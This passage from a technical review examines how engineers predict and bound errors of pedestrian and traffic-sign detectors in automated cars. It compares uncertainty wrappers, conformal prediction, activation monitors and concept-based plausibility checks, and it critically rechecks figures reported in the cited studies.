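In the earlier example of a detector that misses 40% of pedestrians in rain and 10% in dry weather, wrong labels on one in five "rain" images lowered the measured rate for rain to 34%. If one in ten images labelled "dry" is also really rainy, the measured rate for dry weather is 13%, and the formula recovers the true 40%:

$$\frac{0.34 \times 0.9 - 0.13 \times 0.2}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.40$$

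This works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's errors. A dark, blurred pedestrian may well confuse both CLIP and the detector, and Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold. They derive extra terms for this case but leave them out in practice, because estimating them would take too much manual work.

They tested the correction on the celebrity portraits, which have hand-made labels. It worked well for women in hats. The classifier failed to recognise 69% of them, and the correction raised the estimate from 38% with CLIP's labels alone to 61%. For people with a hat and no beard, the true rate was 51%, but the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%. The search still placed the six weakest subgroups, according to the hand-made labels, among its first seven, so it seems better at finding weak subgroups than at measuring how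 weak they are.

The results on traffic images are less convincing. Gannamaneni and colleagues first removed small pedestrians, who are hard to label and whose size would otherwise have dominated the search. For a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100k, a large collection of driving images, the weakest subgroup was pedestrians who were partly hidden and not blurred. Its corrected miss rate was 22%, against an average of about 6%.

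The occlusion labels came with the data set, and the result for occlusion agrees with other studies. "Not blurred" is harder to believe as a weakness, yet it appears in all five of the weakest subgroups. When the researchers checked the blur labels, only 48% of the pedestrians labelled "not blurred" were sharp, while the label "blurred" was right 71% of the time. The formula therefore divides by 0.19 (0.48 + 0.71 − 1), which magnifies small differences. If the detector missed 7% of the pedestrians labelled sharp and 5% of those labelled blurred, the corrected miss rate for sharp pedestrians would be 12.5%. If the true share were 6 percentage points above or below 48%, about the error expected from a sample of 60, the corrected rate would be 11% or 16%, respectively.

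The correction can produce impossible values. For a network that recognises people in railway images, Gannamaneni and colleagues report a corrected error rate of exactly 100% for young people with dark skin. But the difference from the average that they report for this subgroup implies a rate of about 110%, so they apparently capped it at 100%.

Wrong labels are only part of the difficulty. On Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, another network's weakest subgroup was adults labelled as having dark skin, with a corrected error rate of 10.5% against an average of 1.5%. Only about 55% of the pedestrians with that label had dark skin. Labelling the subgroup's 690 pedestrians by hand could show how much of the weakness remains. It would still be necessary to separate the effect of skin colour from those of dark clothing and dim light because, as the Lamarr Institute cautions, poor results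 for one feature can come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

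## Can an introspective model bound the risk of error while the car drives?

A rule such as "over 30 m away and more than half hidden" can help engineers before a car goes on sale. A car could also use an introspective model on the road to estimate how much it can rely on the network at that moment. The error rate observed in a leaf is not reliable enough for this, because a leaf with few cases can be free of errors by luck. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) therefore proposed the uncertainty wrapper, which gives each leaf an upper bound on its error rate. Kläs's group at Fraunhofer IESE has done most of the later work on uncertainty wrappers.

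### The same sign in New York and Mannheim

The wrapper treats the network as a black box and runs alongside it. Its quality model measures factors that can make an image harder to read, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree uses these factors to assign the image to a leaf, and the wrapper uses that leaf's bound on the risk of error as its estimate for the image. A separate scope model uses factors such as the GPS position to check whether the car is where the developers intended the network to work.

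Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give an example in which a network reports a speed limit of 50 three times:

| GPS position | Rain | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0 mm/h | 100% |
| Mannheim | 0 mm/h | 0.2% |
| Mannheim | 7 mm/h | 1.7% |

The bounds hold with 99.99% confidence. New York is presumably outside the intended area, so the 100% reflects a lack of evidence about how often the network errs there, not a finding that it has misread the sign. If *s* is the probability that the car is outside the area and *u* is the leaf's bound, a cautious way to combine them is *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*, which counts every output outside the area as wrong.

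Engineers choose the tree's splits with one data set and calculate the bounds with another, the calibration set, because bounds calculated from the first would be too low.

### How many error-free cases a bound needs

Suppose that the network's true error rate in a leaf is *p*. The probability that *n* independent calibration cases contain no error is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to α, where 1 − α is the chosen confidence:

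$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With 200 error-free cases and a confidence of 99.9%, the bound on the error rate is about 3.4%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing 200 cases without an error would be less than 1 in 1,000. For small bounds at this confidence, the bound is close to 6.9/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, so a bound of 0.01% takes about 69,000 error-free cases. For the same bound, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% takes only a third more cases.

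If the leaf contains *k* errors, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

One error in 200 cases raises the bound from 3.4% to about 4.5%.

All the leaves share one calibration set, so a larger tree has weaker bounds. For 100,000 error-free cases, spread evenly, the bounds at 99.9% confidence are:

| Leaves | Cases per leaf | Bound for each leaf |
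|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.69% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

Merging leaves helps only if the network does about equally well in all of them. If an engineer merges a leaf of dry images with a leaf of wet images in which the network often errs, those errors also raise the bound for dry images, and more data cannot bring that bound below the merged leaf's true error rate.

The 99.9% confidence also applies to each leaf separately. With 500 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach about 39% (1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>), compared with 1% for 10 leaves. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence in all 500 bounds together can divide α by 500, but this raises the bound for a leaf with 200 error-free cases from 3.4% to 6.4%.

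### When 200 images are only 20 tests

The calculation assumes that the calibration cases are representative of future driving, including conditions the table doesn't record. Suppose the tree has no fog factor, and in one leaf the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear air and 30% in fog. If 1% of the leaf's cases are in fog, its overall error rate is about 0.8%. With enough data, the bound will be close to this rate and correct over the whole year, but on a foggy morning the detector will miss 30% of the pedestrians in that leaf.

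The cases also have to be independent, which video frames are not. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used photographs of German traffic signs, with about 30 of each sign taken as a car approached. They added nine kinds of artificial disturbance, such as rain, haze and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. Their convolutional neural network (the usual type for images) classified 91.7% of the full test set correctly. They required at least 200 calibration images in each leaf and used a confidence of 0.999.

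They calibrated the wrapper with ten images from each series, so the 200 images in a leaf could come from only 20 series. As they point out, errors within a series tend to occur together, because conditions such as dirt on the lens hardly change from one image to the next. In the extreme case, where the network gets each series either entirely right or entirely wrong, the leaf contains only 20 independent tests, and its bound is 29% instead of 3.4%. The correct figure is probably between the two. They also used each of the 392 original calibration series 28 times, with different disturbances, which weakens independence further.

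Engineers could count series instead of images, but they would lose most of their apparent data. The problem also arises outside video. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to a network that classifies blood cells, with 2.3 million calibration cases from just 33 people.

### Ten images of one traffic sign

Using a series of images can also reduce errors. Groß and colleagues took a majority vote over all the images of a sign seen so far, which lowered the average error rate across the ten-image series from 7.9% to 5.6%. By the tenth image, the error rate was 3.7%.

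The vote's uncertainty is harder to estimate. Multiplying the uncertainties of the individual images would be valid only if their errors were independent. For ten images with an uncertainty of 5% each, this gives about 1 in 10 trillion, which is far too low if the same dirt covers the lens in all ten. Groß and colleagues instead fitted a second tree with four additional factors: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the images that agree.

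They compared the methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

| Uncertainty of the vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
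| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Tree with the four additional factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a better Brier score than the latest estimate alone, even though it is by far the most overconfident method. A safety engineer should therefore not rely only on the Brier score to choose a method.

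The best leaf of the second tree had a bound of 0.72%, which applied to 65.9% of the test cases. The lowest bound from the single-image wrapper was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases. If a similar share of the calibration data fell into the best leaf, that leaf held about 72,000 images. Its bound would then mainly reflect real errors rather than a lack of data, so more images would hardly lower it.

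Two of the four factors, the share in agreement and the summed certainty, were enough for the best score, which keeps the tree small. A condition like "the last eight images agreed" is also easy to understand. But neither factor is a road condition, so an engineer can't use them to restrict the operational design domain or plan a test drive.

### One millimetre, 27 percentage points

A decision tree's uncertainty estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) examined this in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, using YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, and pedestrians up to 25 m away in the CARLA simulator. In one of their examples, the estimate rises from 16% for a pedestrian 11.450 m away to 43% at 11.451 m. If the car brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 30%, noise in the measured distance could make it brake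 and release repeatedly.

One remedy is a fuzzy tree, in which a case can belong partly to several branches. For one pedestrian 8.76 m away, half the weight goes to a leaf with an uncertainty of 38% and a quarter each to leaves with 8% and 24%:

$$0.5 \times 0.38 + 0.25 \times 0.08 + 0.25 \times 0.24 = 0.27$$

The estimate now changes gradually with distance, but an engineer may have to examine up to 256 leaves to explain it if the tree has eight levels. Soft trees work similarly, with S-shaped curves for the weights. A random forest also smooths the jumps. Gerber and colleagues fitted all the models to 1.2 million cases and used about 400,000 more for calibration and another 400,000 for testing:

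| Model | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |

YOLOv3 failed on about 28% of the pedestrians, and always predicting this average would give a Brier score of 0.203. All four models score better than this baseline, and the forest scores slightly better than the single tree. Gerber and colleagues still consider the forest less attractive in many cases because it is overconfident.

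However, the overconfidence figures may be misleading. This part of the Brier score is normally calculated by grouping cases with the same estimate and comparing that estimate with the group's error rate. A single tree produces only a few different estimates, but the other models can give almost every pedestrian a different one. A group of one pedestrian has an error rate of either 0 or 100%, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of 10% counts as wrong. Nearly all of the soft tree's Brier score (0.16238 of 0.16239) counts as unreliability, which fits this explanation. Grouping the estimates into wider ranges would make the comparison fairer.

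The single tree still has an advantage for safety. Its bound applies to an identifiable group of cases, and anyone can check it by counting the errors in that group. An average over hundreds of trees does not correspond to any such group.

### The network's own estimate and conformal prediction

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to do this. The network can output the uncertainty directly, such as a softmax score or a predicted variance. Developers can also run it several times with small random changes to its parameters, or train several networks, and measure how much the results differ. None of these methods needs a rain sensor, and the estimates can reflect disturbances that nobody has identified. But the estimates have no statistical guarantee, and an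 engineer cannot see which road condition raised the uncertainty.

Calibration can correct a network's uncertainty estimates on average. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) added an output to a camera and lidar detector that predicts the variance of each box's position and orientation. They then rescaled these predictions with one constant per quantity, fitted to 30% of the nuScenes validation data. Each constant applies in all conditions, so if the network is overconfident in rain and too cautious in dry weather, the correction can be right on average but wrong in both.

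Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as a technique that makes no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. It produces a range or a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose that an engineer has 99 calibration images and wants 90% coverage. The engineer measures how far the detector's box is off in each, sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, for instance 12 pixels. For a new image, the error will be at most 12 pixels with a probability of at least 90%. In general, the position in the sorted list is

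$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and α is now the permitted share of failures. The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order. This requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. As *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, coverage may fail when the data change, for example if the car drives into weather that is missing from the calibration set.

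The 90% is also only an overall average. If coverage is 95% in clear air and 45% in fog, and 10% of the images show fog, the average is still 90%. One can calibrate separately for each condition, but *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that this takes a lot of data, because every class needs its own calibration set. With the 200 cases of a small leaf and a target of 99.9%, *k* is 201. There is no 201st case, so the only valid answer is the set of all possible traffic signs.

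*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that the standard guarantee loses its relevance when the calibration set is small. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but the engineer has only one, which may be unrepresentative. The paper proposes a guarantee that stays meaningful for calibration sets of any size and recommends it especially when each group is calibrated separately. The wrapper's bound already allows for an unrepresentative calibration set through its confidence level, which is one reason it needs so many cases.

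In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared both methods with the network's own estimates. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single outputs, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to the conditions and came closest to the promised coverage in each one. In an earlier comparison by Jöckel and Kläs, the wrapper also outperformed an ensemble of networks, especially when training data were scarce. Both comparisons come from the group that develops the wrapper, so an independent one would carry more weight.

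### What the car does with the number

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes two basic ways to use an uncertainty estimate. An uncertainty supervisor replaces the network's output with the worst case if the estimate exceeds a limit. A safety margin selector needs the uncertainty of every possible value, and picks one cautious enough to meet the limit. In both, the limit can be fixed or depend on the situation, for example on whether a driver is supervising.

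Their example is a truck that follows another and estimates how much grip the leading truck has. At 70 km/h, the leading truck needs about 24 m to brake to a halt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 17.5 m with 1.1. If the following truck underestimates this grip, it follows too closely. Without a reliable estimate it has to assume 1.1. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average distances in their simulation were:

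| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m |
| Same uncertainty in all situations | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Safety margin selector with a variable limit | 10.4 m |

With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best method shortened the distance by only 13%, from 33.4 to 29.0 m. The simulation used assumed friction values and estimation errors, and did not include a real network or truck.

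This simulation limited uncertainty to 0.001% with a supervising driver and 0.0001% without one. Meeting the stricter limit at 99.9% confidence would require about 6.9 million independent, error-free cases in a single leaf. The best bound in the traffic-sign experiment was 0.72%, which is 7,200 times that limit. A higher uncertainty may be acceptable for misread speed limits, but a supervisor as strict as the one in the simulation would never have accepted that network's output.

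A missed pedestrian is a harder case because there is no box to which the wrapper could attach an estimate. In CARLA, the simulator supplied the distance and occlusion of every pedestrian, including those YOLOv3 missed. On the road, another sensor would have to supply these values, and it would have to detect the pedestrian to do so. Engineers could instead use the tree to find the distance up to which the bound on misses is acceptable in the current rain and light, and limit the speed so that the car can stop within that distance. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car can stop within 20 m from about 52 km/h and within 15 m from about 43 km/h. If the bound is unacceptable at any useful distance, or if the car leaves the intended area, it has to stop safely or hand over to a driver in good time.

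### If the rain sensor is wrong

If the rain sensor in the Mannheim example sticks at 0 mm/h, the wrapper reports a bound of 0.2% in heavy rain instead of 1.7%. The network may work as it did in testing, but the car relies on it too much.

Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor errors by calibrating the wrapper with the sensor's readings instead of the true weather. The "dry" leaf then includes images where the sensor missed the rain, so its bound also covers errors on those images. Gerber and colleagues used the simulator's exact weather settings, so their bounds do not cover sensor errors.

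This does not help with a sensor that breaks after calibration. If the car detects the fault, it can use the highest bound among the leaves that are still possible, here the 1.7% for rain. An undetected fault is more dangerous, particularly if it also affects the network. For example, if a second network detects rain from the same camera image, dirt on the lens could hide both the rain and the pedestrian.

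### Tests on vehicles

Beemelmanns and colleagues installed their detector in a research car and displayed its uncertainty to an operator in real time. The network itself produced the estimates, which included no named factors or bounds for particular conditions.

A test at the University of Magdeburg, reported in 2026, came closer to the use that Kläs's group has in mind. According to heise online's *Autonomous vehicles*, an autonomous shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras reliably detected disturbances from fog, rain and snow. It partly compensated for moderate rain and snow, and was designed to stop if data quality fell below a threshold. In extreme conditions the shuttle sometimes stood still as a precaution, which the university thinks should be improved before regular operation. The threshold applies to sensor data quality, so it does not limit how often the network errs.

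Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the institute and IAV, an automotive engineering company, applied the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components, but it gives no results from a vehicle. The published experiments on road scenes used simulated or artificially altered images, so there is still no public evidence that the bounds hold in real traffic.

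CONTROL, a German project with 24 partners and a budget of €29 million, could help show whether an introspective model can bound the risk of error while the car drives. It runs from October 2025 to September 2028, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL*. TU Braunschweig (2025) describes vehicles that evaluate uncertainty while operating and adjust their speed or take controlled evasive action in response. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* reports work on ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification for describing and measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

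## What is gained and lost by reading the network's internal signals instead?

An activation monitor predicts a detector's errors from the detector's internal signals. The detector already computes these signals for every image, whereas an introspective model needs a source for its factors. Like a network's own uncertainty estimates, the monitor can react to a condition that nobody has listed, but it does not identify the condition.

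Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, sort the methods for spotting perception errors on the road into four families:

| Family | What it uses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The network's own confidence or uncertainty | The network may express its confidence badly |
| Performance metric | A second model that estimates how well the network is doing | Higher computing cost, and depends on the chosen metric |
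| Inconsistency | Disagreement between sensors or algorithms, such as a detector and a tracker | Fails if all of them make the same mistake |
| Past experience | Records of how the network did in the same place or in similar scenes | Limited to what the records cover |

Most activation monitors for detectors belong to the performance-metric family. The survey lists three basic inputs for such methods: raw sensor data, the network's intermediate signals and its final output. It does not list hand-labelled factors such as occlusion, so the two lines of research have developed largely separately.

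### From feature maps to an alarm

Each layer of a detector produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position in the image. ResNet-50, a network that many detectors use for this purpose, has four main stages with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 maps. A monitor can compress each map *A* of height *H* and width *W* to its average:

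$$f = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{ij}$$

This leaves 3,840 numbers per image. Researchers then run the detector on labelled images, mark every image in which it missed at least one object, and train a classifier to predict the mark from the averages. This requires the true boxes but no factor labels.

Averaging discards most of the information about where in the image something went wrong. The mark is also crude, since one missed car in the distance counts as much as five missed pedestrians at the kerb. Crowded images get the mark more often, so a monitor could do quite well just by recognising busy streets. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it misses at least one object in 14% of images containing three objects and 64% of images containing 20.

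### Four layers instead of one

Earlier monitors mostly used only the last layer. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) proposed Layer Feature Attention, which uses all four layers. It converts each layer's averages into a vector, with all vectors the same length. A small transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each input, then combines these vectors into one prediction.

They tested it on 7,481 images from KITTI and the 100,000 images of BDD100K, using the detectors Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. They trained each detector on one part of the data, trained the monitor on the detector's errors in a second part, and tested the monitor on a third. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the monitor assigns a higher risk to a random image with an error than to a random one without. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

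| Data and detector | Detector's own scores | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Using signals from four layers gave the best result every time. But on BDD100K, where weather and light vary more, this beat the detector's own confidence scores by less than 2 percentage points, and using the last layer alone did worse than those scores.

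The AUROC describes only the ranking. To raise an alarm, the monitor also needs a threshold. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, Layer Feature Attention overlooked just 3% of the images with errors. Its F1 score of 0.805 then implies a precision of about 69%, so nearly a third of its alarms were false. It must also have flagged at least 26% of the images without errors. This follows from the AUROC, because an image with an error always ranks above one without if the first is over the threshold and the second is under it:

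$$\text{AUROC} \ge \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

For DETR on KITTI, Layer Feature Attention overlooked 21% of the images with errors, compared with 6% for the last layer alone. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors on KITTI, but their figures suggest it made many. If the F1 score refers to images with errors, the last-layer results are possible only if DETR missed something in at least 59% of the test images.

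The weights show which layers the monitor relied on. On KITTI, half the weight went to the second layer, and on BDD100K, two thirds went to the third. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper layers are more useful when weather and light vary. But they trained and tested on each data set separately, so their results cannot show how the monitor would perform on unfamiliar roads.

### When the images are unfamiliar

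Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did test this, though not on driving data. They used a YOLOv8 detector and the people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal signals with the output of DINO, a network that learned general visual features without labels. It compresses each of the two into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them:

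$$s = \frac{e_{\text{YOLO}} \cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{YOLO}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{DINO}} \rVert}$$

Training brings the vectors together for images in which YOLOv8 finds everyone and drives them apart for the others. The monitor accepts an image if *s* is above 0.843. The design is meant to be safe by default. Two random vectors with this many components are almost always close to a right angle, so if a strange image produced arbitrary vectors, the monitor would reject it.

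Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 finds everyone. They did this with images that YOLOv8 had also been trained on, so the rate for new images may be higher. They then left the threshold unchanged for six kinds of unfamiliar images. The table shows what percentage of the people YOLOv8 found:

| Test images | All images | Images the monitor accepted | Best alternative monitor |
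|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Average of all six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The monitor raises the percentage by rejecting images in which YOLOv8 misses many people, not by helping YOLOv8 find more of them. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images it rejected, so it is unclear how often a car would have to operate without its detector.

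On unfamiliar images, the gain shrank from 20 percentage points to 5. YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted, so the safe default often failed. The paper's conclusion states a recall of 85% on unfamiliar images as well, but its results contradict this. In bad weather, the most relevant case for driving, the gain was also only about 5 points.

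Some of the alternative monitors learn only what ordinary images look like and flag anything unusual. Three of them had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54 on ordinary photographs, hardly better than guessing, because YOLOv8 also misses people in normal pictures. Learning from actual errors gave an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 0.80 on unfamiliar images. A classifier that learned from the same errors but used only DINO's output raised the percentage of people found to 69.1%, while one that also used YOLOv8's signals raised it to 83.7%. No matching test used those signals without DINO, so DINO's contribution is unknown.

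### What a flagged frame tells an engineer

Suppose a monitor flags 400 of the 10,000 frames from a test drive. The engineer knows that many of these frames probably contain a missed road user, but not where it is or why the detector missed it. Someone still has to look at the flagged frames, but this is much less work than checking all 10,000. Even false alarms can be useful. In some of them, Keser and Knoll found that the detector had correctly identified a bicycle or a distant vehicle that the annotators had overlooked.

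However, a flag doesn't show which road condition caused it, so the engineer cannot use it to limit the operational design domain or guide a test drive. The engineer could label the flagged frames with factors and fit a decision tree to them, but the monitor was supposed to make those labels unnecessary. The missing reason matters less while the car is driving, because the car can slow down or hand over to the driver whatever the cause of the flag.

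### Legs that belong to nobody

As a middle course, researchers can translate internal signals into concepts that people can name. Schwalbe (2022) developed this approach for the networks in automated cars in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*. She attaches a small linear model to one layer of a finished detector and, without changing the detector, trains the linear model on a few labelled images to recognise a concept, for example legs. Engineers can then check whether the network distinguishes concepts that matter for its task, such as eyes, and ignores concepts that should not matter, such as a person's height.

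Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used such concepts to look for missed people. Their rule is that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the internal signals indicate a leg but the detector draws no box around a person there, something is probably wrong. The check works as follows:

1. Five small models give every position in the image a score between 0 and 1 for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. Suppose that the leg scores 0.8 at one position, the ankle 0.5 and the rest 0.
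2. The check combines these into one score *b* for "some body part". In the version used here, two scores *x* and *y* combine to *x* + *y* − *xy*, which gives 0.9.
3. The person score *p* is the confidence of the detector's box at that position, or 0 if there is no box.
4. The rule "if there is a body part, there is a person" is then true to the degree

$$T = 1 - b + b\,p$$

5. The alarm value is 1 − *T*. Without a box it is 0.9. With a box of confidence 0.95 it is only 0.045.
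6. The check averages the alarm values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head in the data. It flags the image if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested this on COCO with two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. The AUROC for single pixels was 0.83 and 0.85, although a high value is easier to reach when most pixels are background. For whole images, it was only 0.63 and 0.70.

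They report that 27.7% of the test images contained a substantial missed area, which is consistent only with their other results for Mask R-CNN. At that rate, flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.43, while the check reached 0.47 at its best threshold. For EfficientDet, the check caught 10% of the faulty images with 95% precision at one threshold, and 98% with 60% precision at another. But EfficientDet probably made errors in about half of the images or more, so the second result may be little better than flagging them all.

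Part of the problem is that the small concept models recognise body parts poorly. The overlap between predicted and true areas ranged from 6% for ankles in EfficientDet to 42% for eyes in Mask R-CNN. A false alarm may therefore come from a concept model rather than the detector.

Unlike an activation monitor, the check needs no examples of the detector's errors, and it identifies which rule was broken and where in the image. In the images that broke the rule most clearly, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whom an obstacle cut in two, and seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. An engineer can collect more training images of these cases.

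### Checking a box by its parts

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses body parts to catch the opposite error, a box drawn where there is no person. Its check cuts out the image inside each box and passes it to a separate concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and then classifies the image from those scores alone. The check does not read the detector's internal signals. The concepts are five parts of a person (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five parts of a car, such as the wheels and licence plate. If the model's classification differs from the detector's, the check raises an alarm.

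The results for pedestrians depended almost entirely on retraining:

| Detector and data | Precision of alarms | False positives caught |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 on COCO, no retraining | 31% | 4% |
| SqueezeDet on KITTI, no retraining | 83% | 1% |
| SqueezeDet on KITTI, after retraining | 72% | 95% |

For the last row, Keser and colleagues retrained the model on SqueezeDet's own mistakes in KITTI. The check can in principle work with any detector, but there is no evidence that the 95% would hold for another detector without new training.

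Bad weather affected the concepts themselves. Artificial fog reduced an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy for people from 89% to 35%. A filter that removes the effects of colour and lighting kept it at 85% in fog, but only 65% in snow.

This kind of check starts from a box the detector has drawn, so it can never find a pedestrian the detector missed. In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) therefore plans to build the concepts into the detector, but acknowledges that reducing an image to a few concepts can lose important details.

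The concept names can also mislead. Keser and colleagues trained the concepts and the final answer together, and concept scores in such models can carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with the concept (*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). In bird images, for example, a score for "curved beak" may reflect signs of the species elsewhere in the picture (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026). Similarly, a score for "leg" could partly reflect the pavement. A decision tree's "over 30 m away" does not have this weakness if someone measured the distance.

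### Has anyone measured the price of comprehensibility?

The three approaches have quite different strengths:

| | Named factors | Activation monitor | Concept check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive power | Clearly better than guessing for single objects | AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93 for whole images | AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70 for whole images with missed people |
| Labels needed | True boxes and every factor | True boxes | Concepts in some images, and often the detector's errors |
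| What an engineer learns | A condition, such as distance | That an image is suspect | Which part is missing or has no owner |
| Unforeseen conditions | No reaction unless a recorded factor also changes | Can react, but gained only 5 points in the one test above | Works only while the concepts remain recognisable |

The figures for predictive power are not comparable across columns. Ponn and colleagues predicted whether a detector would find a particular object, while Keser and Knoll predicted whether a detector would miss anything in an image, using different data and mostly different detectors. None of the studies discussed here compares an introspective model with an activation monitor on the same detector and data, so they do not directly measure how much predictive power engineers lose by using only named factors.

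In Kim and colleagues' experiment with game images, neuron activity added at most 5.1 percentage points to the precision of the best rules for correct images. Rules that use only named factors therefore lose little precision there, but a game favours named factors because software sets nearly every condition.

The other result suggests that using inputs people can name loses slightly more accuracy. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) predicted when an automated car would have to return control to its driver, up to seven seconds ahead. Data on the car's state, such as speed, steering angle and acceleration, gave an accuracy of 78.8%, and camera images gave 85.1%. Combining both with the car's planned path gave 89.1%. People can name the quantities in the state data, but Kuhn fed them into a neural network, so the model was not comprehensible. The comparison is also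 indirect, because the images were not a detector's internal signals and a car can hand back control for reasons unrelated to detection.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by taking one detector, splitting one data set by scene, and predicting the same misses from the factors, from the internal signals and from both. If adding the signals barely improved the predictions, engineers would lose little by using the readable model. A large improvement would probably mean that the table of factors lacked something important, as Kurzidem and colleagues' table lacked fog density. Leaving all foggy scenes out of the training data would show how well each model predicts misses in a condition it was not trained on. For the comparison to apply on the road, the factors would need to come from the car's sensors instead of hand-made labels.

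## How much complexity does a useful explanation need?

Using only named factors may reduce the model's predictive power, and keeping the model small may reduce it further. A random forest may capture important conditions that a three-leaf tree misses, but unlike the tree, it is too complex for anyone to read.

Houben and colleagues list four goals for interpretable proxies: accuracy on new examples, fidelity to the network, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. They note that these goals usually conflict. For an introspective model, accuracy and fidelity are the same goal, because its task is to predict how the network performs.

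### Counting factors, depth, leaves and trees

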